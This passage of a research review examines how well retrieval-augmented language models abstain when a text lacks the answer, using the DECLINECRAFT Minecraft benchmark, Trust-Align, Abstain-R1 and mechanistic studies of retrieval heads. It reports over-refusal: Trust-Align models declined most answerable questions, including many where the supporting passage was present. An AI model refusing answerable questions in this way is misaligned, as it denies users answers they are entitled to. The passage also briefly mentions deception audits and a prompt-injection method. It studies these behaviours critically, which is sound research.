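Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, measured how much two earlier methods relied on this shortcut. Their benchmark has 1,000 questions about *Minecraft*, a video game whose developers keep adding items and creatures. The models could search a copy of the game's wiki from 31 March 2025. Of the questions, 700 are about facts in that copy and 300 are about facts from pages created later.

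One of the unanswerable questions is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page on the item until July 2025. The search returns passages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, which could lead a model to guess. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B, in thinking mode, answered that the item was not recognised in the game and would give 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call the second reply a *premise denial* and count it as an error, because a model's training does not cover what the developers added later.

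They also checked whether the models had learned the newer pages in training, by asking the unanswerable questions without any search. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%, but its training data end before any of those pages existed, so its correct answers must have been guesses based on older rules of the game. The test is unusually well protected against models having already seen the answers.

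Across 27 models, some run both with and without thinking, the average rate of correct abstention was 17.1% without retrieved text and 56.4% with five retrieved passages. When the models could ask for up to two further rounds of search, the rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that futile searches make models less likely to abstain. Larger models gave more accurate answers, but the rate of correct abstention was not significantly higher in larger or newer models, so waiting for better models may not be enough.

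With retrieved passages, thinking raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points in six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount in seven others. The effect was more consistent in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where most Qwen models abstained less often with thinking.

Thakur and colleagues then tested models of two sizes trained with Trust-Align, Song and colleagues' method for teaching models to refuse when the documents lack the answer. They also tested Abstain-R1, which rewards explained abstentions. They compared each released model with the Qwen2.5 model its developers started from. The table gives results with five retrieved passages. Values marked "about" are calculated from the others.

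| Model | Unanswerable: correctly abstained | Answerable: attempted | Answerable: accuracy | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | – | – |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% | about 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% | 60.5% |
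| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% | 57.4% |

All three trained models correctly abstained on nearly nine out of ten unanswerable questions. But the Trust-Align models attempted fewer than half of the answerable questions. They were about as accurate as before when they answered, but their accuracy across all answerable questions fell by more than half. Abstain-R1's accuracy on answerable questions fell much less, from 49.1% for its starting model to 44.9%.

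### How much of the loss is a mismatch

Neither Trust-Align nor Abstain-R1 was designed for this test. Thakur and colleagues accept a correct answer from the model's memory, while Trust-Align trains a model to withhold any answer that the documents do not support. Abstain-R1's reinforcement learning used no retrieved text. Thakur and colleagues therefore say that their results show how well the methods work in a new setting rather than at the tasks they were designed for.

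For Trust-Align, this difference explains only a small part of the refusals. The search returned the passage with the required fact for 91% of the answerable questions, so at most about 63 of the 700 lacked it. Trust-Align 3B refused 395. Even if it was right to refuse all 63, it refused more than 330 questions for which it had been given the passage. Some of these may have required an inference that the model did not make. Thakur and colleagues also used their own prompt, which may have caused some refusals because Trust-Align was trained with a different one. But in Song and colleagues' tests, another Trust-Align model had already refused between a third and two-thirds of answerable questions, so the new result looks like the same over-refusal on different material.

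The refusals were only slightly selective. The starting model's accuracy was 43.2% on the 395 questions that Trust-Align 3B refused, and works out at about 57% on the other 305. The trained model tended to refuse harder questions, but it also refused many that the starting model could answer. For the 7B models, the corresponding figures are 52.4% and about 65%.

An instruction can have a similar effect without any training. Thakur and colleagues gave six other models a single retrieved passage and an instruction to answer only from the context. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions and 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. Many refusals of answerable questions were correct, because only 46% of those questions came with the right passage. Trust-Align received five passages, so refusing was justified much less often.

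Most of Abstain-R1's improvement came from its prompt. Using that prompt with the untrained model raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 75.7%, which is 40 of the 52 points between the starting model and the trained one. Training added the other 12 points, a gain of nearly four standard errors on 300 questions. Attempted questions fell by only 2.8 points with training, which could be chance. So training on problems without retrieved text improved abstention with retrieved text, a modest but fairly clear case of transfer.

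Thakur and colleagues conclude that training for abstention moved the models along the existing trade-off between answering and abstaining but not beyond it. They drew that trade-off from the best results of much larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, abstained as reliably as Abstain-R1 and attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions. The untrained Qwen2.5-3B was well below this line. At nearly the same rate of attempts, Gemma 3 27B abstained correctly on 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, twice as many. Getting a model of 3 billion weights close to the line is therefore an improvement, although someone able to run a larger model could get a better balance without this training. Gemma 4 31B abstained correctly 83.3% of the time and still attempted 95.7% of the answerable questions. (It had also helped to check the questions and score the answers, but its advantage over Trust-Align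 is too large for that to explain.)

Whether a trained model is preferable to its starting model depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. With 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-p$ for a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-3B would earn about 344 points on the 1,000 questions and lose $p$ for each of about 530 errors. Trust-Align 3B would earn about 159 points and lose $p$ about 180 times, so it scores higher when $p$ is above roughly 0.5. The threshold is about 1 for Trust-Align 7B and only about 0.1 for Abstain-R1. Abstain-R1 is therefore better than its starting model for almost any purpose, while Trust-Align is better only where errors are heavily penalized. These thresholds assume that 30% of questions are unanswerable, as in the benchmark, and all three would be higher if that share were smaller.

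### What each kind of test can establish

A hidden benchmark chosen by the developers tests the intended behaviour, so if a method fails on it, they cannot object that the test measured something else. Chen and colleagues required theirs to involve the same cause of failure as the scored benchmarks but to use different material. Success is harder to interpret, because the developers also decide how different the material is. SummEdits, for example, is similar enough to LLM-AggreFact that a model could do well on it by getting better at judging claims. A single hidden benchmark can also mislead, as in the prompt-injection result, where there was a large gain on the hidden benchmark and none on two others.

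A hidden benchmark also becomes less useful each time someone uses it to choose between methods. Suppose three equally good methods each get a score with a standard error of 3.5 points, which is typical of a test with 200 examples. On average, the highest score will be about 3 points too high. The audit in Chen and colleagues' design matters because a fresh test would remove this bias.

An open-ended audit has no fixed questions for a method to fit, and it can reveal harm that benchmarks miss. In audits for deception, one method that had slightly improved every scored benchmark left the model with a Petri score of 8.1, worse than the 7.5 it scored without training. A higher place on the leaderboard also did not always mean better behaviour in the audits. The winning method for deception scored 5.7 and a method near the middle scored 5.4, a difference within the margin of error.

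An audit for fabrication, however, depends on a judge that can compare every claim with a source, and the judges in FACTS Grounding often got this wrong. A score from 1 to 10 for the worst moment in a conversation also does not measure how often the model hallucinates, or whether it now leaves out more of what the source says. Scores for one turn and five turns are not directly comparable, because longer conversations give a model more chances to make a mistake.

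An outside benchmark is the best protection against tests that happen to suit a method, because its developers have no reason to favour that method. Thakur and colleagues found that the Trust-Align models refused most answerable questions about a subject that Song and colleagues had never considered. They also ran the untrained model with Abstain-R1's prompt to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training. However, a model may do poorly on an outside benchmark because the benchmark's developers had a different idea of what the model should do. When the retrieved passages lack the answer, a lawyer might want the model to refuse, but the benchmark Thakur and colleagues used counts such refusals as errors.

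The benchmark's data could largely settle this, because Thakur and colleagues know for each answerable question whether the search returned the passage with the required fact. Reporting Trust-Align's refusals separately for questions with and without that passage would show how many were mistakes by the method's own standard.

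## Why gains carry over to other tasks or fail to

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on dictionaries of numbers made it better at finding answers in documents, and fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on short passages made its news summaries more faithful. But when Jones and colleagues trained all of Orca's weights on lists of names, the model fabricated more on real documents.

Five explanations could account for these differences. Training may teach surface features of the task, change how much the model relies on the text versus its memory, or teach guessing by including answers the model cannot support. Some methods may do less damage because they change the model less, and training may connect abstention to an internal signal that support is missing. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. Some studies test for causes by changing a component or the training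 data and recording the effect.

### Surface features of the task

A model that has learned surface features, such as layout or answer length, should improve only on tests that share those features. Two results fit this prediction. Orca lost line breaks after training on names, and the prompt-injection method worked on two benchmarks but failed on two others.

A program can make an unfaithful answer for training by swapping a name in a faithful one, but the result is often incoherent, so a model can learn to reject it without checking the text. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared such swaps with more natural errors. They produced these errors by switching off 100 of the model's *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the one the model is writing.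 These 100 heads normally copy from the context. Without them, the model made errors much like its ordinary ones, most often giving incomplete information and next most often inventing some.

Huang and colleagues then trained Llama 2 models (released in 2023) to write faithful answers after one marker and unfaithful answers after another. In use, the model gets the faithful marker. An extra step calculates the next-token probabilities under both markers and favours tokens that are more likely under the faithful one. The table shows the percentage of statements that MiniCheck found supported, averaged across five sets of long-answer questions.

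| Training | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful answers only | 73.0 | 74.4 |
| Faithful and unfaithful answers | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| The same, with the extra step | 82.4 | 83.8 |

Training on bad answers made by swapping names or relations gave only marginal improvements. The researchers varied the kind of bad answer, so this comparison is an intervention. The result is consistent with the model having learned to spot odd names, but swaps also cover fewer kinds of error, which would limit the improvement too.

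The trained models probably did not improve just by saying less. Human readers gave the larger model's answers 3.8 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 3.2 after training on faithful answers alone. But on one set of questions, its answers included 42.8% of the expected claims, down from 47.7%.

The dictionary training and CANOE both produced clear gains on tests that look nothing like the training task, so surface features explain some of the failures to transfer but not these successes.

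### The balance between text and memory

Each layer of a typical language model contains attention heads and a *feed-forward network*. Roughly speaking, the heads bring in information from the context, and the feed-forward networks add what the model learned in training. Both add to a running vector that the model uses to predict the next token. If training against fabrication works by strengthening the context's contribution relative to memory, the gains should be largest where the two conflict, and disabling the components that copy from the context should eliminate them.

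Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified those components and named them *retrieval heads*. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only the sentence answers. A head counts as copying a token if the token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence and is also the one the model writes. The score of head $h$ is

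$$\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|},$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ the set of tokens the head copied. A head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9. Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1 on average.

When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 highest-scoring retrieval heads, every model's score on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads did much less harm. As they removed more retrieval heads, the answers first became incomplete and then included made-up details. When asked about the best thing to do in San Francisco, one model named the Golden Gate Bridge, although the text recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. On questions about recent news articles, removing retrieval heads lowered Mistral-7B's scores by 9.2% and 23.1% in two settings. Removing them had little effect on questions that the model answered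 directly from memory.

These interventions show that retrieval heads help to prevent fabrication, at least in models from 2023 and early 2024, but not that training against fabrication works through the same heads. Wu and colleagues found that chat versions and other descendants of a model kept nearly the same retrieval heads as the original. The heads' scores correlated above 0.8 between related models and below 0.1 between models from different families. Short training on a provoking task is therefore more likely to change how a model uses its existing retrieval heads than to create new ones.

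In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama-2-7B used both the context and its own memory in answers from RAGTruth. Their context score measures how closely each token the model writes resembles the parts of the context that an attention head attends to most. Their memory score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the next-token probabilities. For 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the context score was higher in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones. In the later layers, the memory score was higher in hallucinated answers.

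These are correlations, and the first is partly built into the measure, because an answer that stays close to the context will resemble it whichever head is measured. That may be why nearly every head shows the difference. Sun and colleagues also intervened, by adding noise to the attention of heads that tend to copy and by amplifying the later feed-forward networks. Both changes affected the probability of truthful answers more than the same changes to other components did. In a further test, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward networks whenever the scores suggested a hallucination, and GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat more truthful. This shows that changing the balance between these components can help, but Sun and colleagues did not train the model, so it does not show that fine-tuning changes that balance.

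Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, came closer to testing that. They used direct preference optimisation to train models to prefer their normal answers to answers the same models wrote with their retrieval heads turned off. The training prompts were ordinary chat requests averaging 64 tokens, but the tests used documents of up to 128,000 tokens. In control runs, the rejected answers came from the same model with an equal number of other heads turned off, or from a smaller model. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B at the longest length.

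| Source of the worse answers | Average over seven kinds of task | Writing with citations | Ranking passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.4 | 3.1 | 13.7 |
| Retrieval heads off | 48.7 | 5.3 | 18.2 |
| Other heads off | 47.2 | 3.5 | 11.4 |
| Smaller model | 47.5 | 4.2 | 13.4 |

About half of the average gain also appeared when the worse answers came from a smaller model, so that half does not depend on retrieval heads. The heads matter more clearly for citations and ranking, although the citation score remained very low. After training, the average score of the heads that Ma and Okazaki had switched off rose by 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the others. Training on short chats can therefore both strengthen retrieval heads and improve work with long documents, but the stronger heads may not have caused the improvement.

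Results for Qwen3-8B were weaker. Its average score rose by between about 0.5 and 1.4 points, depending on context length, and at 128,000 tokens switching off random heads worked slightly better than switching off retrieval heads. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to Qwen3 spreading retrieval over more heads, so that others can compensate when some are switched off. They measured performance on long documents and did not count unsupported claims, so their study gives only indirect evidence about fabrication.

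Competition between text and memory explains errors on counterfactual passages well, but it explains errors on lists of random names less well, because a model that invents "Elena Vance" is not recalling a fact about her. CANOE also kept most of its gain on short questions when trained without counterfactual items, so it cannot have learned mainly from conflicts with memory. A direct test would switch off the retrieval heads, or restore their original strength, in a model that already fabricates less after training. If the improvement remained, this explanation would be wrong for that model.

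### Answers that the model cannot support

Training a model on a true answer can teach it to fabricate. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that has never encountered John Estes and is trained to answer "When was John Estes born?" with "1987". The model has no basis for the date, so it may learn to give a plausible year whenever someone asks about an unknown person. If so, fabrication should rise with the share of such answers in the training data.

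Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the proportion of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model, and tested it on questions it had to answer from memory. The model learned the examples with new facts significantly more slowly than those consistent with its existing knowledge. As it eventually learned them, its tendency to hallucinate increased linearly. Because the researchers controlled the mix of examples, this is evidence of a causal effect. It also suggests that stopping training early might avoid some of the harm, since the model learns familiar facts first.

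In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when models did not know an answer, their hallucinated answers tended to mirror the responses to unfamiliar questions in the training data. Changing those responses, for instance to "I don't know", could therefore change whether the model guessed or abstained on other unfamiliar questions.

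Liu and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning to invent facts by teaching it the facts before the task. They first trained one LoRA module on the facts that the answers would require, then froze it and trained a second module on the task, such as writing biographies. During this second stage, the first module supplied each fact the model had to state, so the model did not have to invent any. Finally, they removed the first module and kept the second.

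Liu and colleagues also used invented people to make the model's answers depend more strictly on the knowledge it has. In one version of the data, the facts module contains only Avery Linwood's birth year, and in another only her birthplace. Both versions make the same request for a biography, but the target answer contains only the fact in the current module. The second module therefore has to use whatever knowledge is available instead of learning a fixed biography. They report that models trained this way were more factual than models trained with earlier methods, both on short questions and in longer writing.

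All three studies concern memory. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes that earlier studies of this effect focused mainly on questions without a supplied text. The idea carries over to answering from a text only if a target counts as supported when the text states it, rather than when the model already knows it. For the library notice, the target "For roof repairs, after a winter storm damaged the tiles" would be unsupported even if the model had read about the storm in training. The date of the closure is probably new to the model, but it is in the notice, so a target that states it does not train the model to guess.

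Song and colleagues found that models trained without refusals never refused. This is the closest result to Kang's for supplied text, and it supports the view that the responses a model is trained to give to unanswerable questions shape what it does when a text lacks the answer.

But unsupported targets, which give a model practice at guessing, cannot explain all the harm from supervised fine-tuning. Every target in the names task comes from the list, and nearly every target in CANOE's training set presumably comes from its passage, yet supervised training on these sets still made models worse on some other tasks.

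An experiment like Gekhman's could show how widely the explanation applies. Researchers could add one unsupported detail to 0%, 10% or 30% of otherwise identical training answers, choosing the details so that the model already knows half of them. If fabrication on new documents did not rise with the share of unsupported details, the explanation would not hold for answers based on a supplied text. If it rose only for details the model did not know, the problem would be missing knowledge rather than missing support in the text.

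### How far training moves the model

Supervised fine-tuning may do more harm than reinforcement learning because it changes the model more than the task requires. Suppose the original model answers the question about the library with "For roof repairs" 40% of the time, "Because of roof repairs" 10% of the time and something unsupported 50% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards both supported answers equally can remove the unsupported ones and keep the ratio between the supported ones, which gives 80% and 20%. The KL divergence from the original model is then about 0.69. Supervised training with "Because of roof repairs" as the only target also removes the unsupported answers, but it moves the target answer towards 100%, which raises the divergence to about 2.30.

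Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that the size of this change predicts how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry and using software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. As the model improved at the new task, its scores on those benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning used GRPO without a KL penalty, so nothing in the reward penalized moving away from the original model.

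To predict forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence on the new task, averaging over the original model's answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

This measure reverses the order of the two models in the usual penalty. A curve fitted to it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a toy experiment with a small image classifier. In the toy experiment, the size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%.

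In the toy experiment, the classifier had to label images of digits as even or odd, and any even digit was a correct label for an image of an even digit. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels were closest to the original classifier's own answers and used them for supervised training. The classifier then forgot less than it did after reinforcement learning. So supervised training need not cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning if its targets stay close to the original model's behaviour.

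Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers and penalises wrong ones. Another comparison, on the chemistry questions, separated these two features. Training only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while a method that used wrong examples from another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than the penalty.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports part of this account. GRPO again moved models less and caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and supervised training on answers from a GRPO-trained model also reduced forgetting. But the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and models that moved further did not always forget more. The study estimated divergence from just 100 examples, which could have weakened the correlation, but divergence still looks like one influence among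 several.

Neither study measured fabrication from a supplied text. Their results could explain why CANOE did less damage than supervised fine-tuning on the same questions. They do not explain why CANOE improved news summaries, because a model that fine-tuning leaves unchanged would fabricate as much as before.

Training fewer parameters can still change behaviour a lot. Jones and colleagues trained only ten vectors, using only the names task, yet Vicuna then fabricated far more in clinical notes. They did not report the divergence on the names task, so their results can't confirm or refute the explanation. Reinforcement learning can also remove useful behaviour, as ARENA did with correct abstention.

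A fair test on supplied text would train the same model on CANOE's questions with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, then compare versions that had moved equally far from the original model. Using the reinforcement-learning model's outputs as the supervised targets would help to match those distances. If the supervised versions still fabricated more on other documents, distance from the original model would not explain the difference.

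Huang and colleagues found that models became more faithful to supplied text when the unfaithful answers used in training came from the model being trained than when they came from another model. This fits the advantage of using a model's own outputs, but it also has a simpler explanation, which is that those answers contain the errors the model makes.

### A signal that support is missing

A model may already have information about whether it knows something but not use it to decide whether to answer. Researchers studying models' memory look for *known-entity features*, patterns of internal activity that differ between names a model has learned about and names it has not. Training could connect such a pattern to abstention, in which case a small amount should be enough and the model should abstain correctly on unfamiliar subjects.

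The results of Kang and colleagues fit this prediction, because new responses to some unfamiliar questions carried over to others. Liu and colleagues controlled familiarity by teaching the model invented facts through different numbers of paraphrases. They treated facts with few or no paraphrases as unfamiliar and replaced the answers that depended on them with "I don't know". Both methods change the training data rather than the supposed signal inside the model, so a different mechanism could produce the same behaviour.

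To answer from a supplied text, a model needs a signal that the text contains the fact. Recognising the subject is not enough and could mislead the model. For example, a model may have learned a lot about Super Mario, but the passage doesn't include his country of origin. If familiarity with a subject encourages answering, we would expect models to fabricate more about famous subjects than obscure ones when the passage lacks the answer.

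Retrieval heads might provide the right signal. When models in Wu and colleagues' experiments invented an answer, these heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which carries little information. Perhaps training could teach a model to abstain when its retrieval heads find nothing to copy. So far the evidence is only a correlation between where the heads attend and what the model writes.

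Sun and colleagues used their context and memory scores to detect hallucinations in RAGTruth. They report AUC, the chance that a random hallucinated answer gets a higher hallucination score than a random truthful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their better detector for each of three Llama models scored between 0.75 and 0.82. Other detectors that use the models' internal states scored between 0.60 and 0.81.

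The models' internal activity therefore contains some information about whether an answer is grounded, but possibly not much more than the answer itself does. For Llama-2-7B, one detector that compares the response with the context reached 0.73, close to the 0.75 of Sun and colleagues' best method. These detectors also examine answers that the model has already written, whereas abstention requires a signal before the model starts to answer.

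On the *Minecraft* questions, most of Abstain-R1's gain came from its prompt, which suggests that the model could already recognise many missing answers before training. But the model trained with Trust-Align often refused to answer even when it had the right passage. Training that only taught the model to abstain when it correctly recognised a missing answer would have caused far fewer of these mistakes, so Trust-Align probably also made the model more reluctant to answer in general.

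To test the explanation directly, researchers would have to find a signal in the model, before abstention training, that indicates when the text doesn't support an answer. They would then strengthen or suppress that signal after the training. Strengthening it should make the model abstain even when the answer is in the text, and suppressing it should make the model guess again. If neither change affected abstention, the training must have worked through something else.
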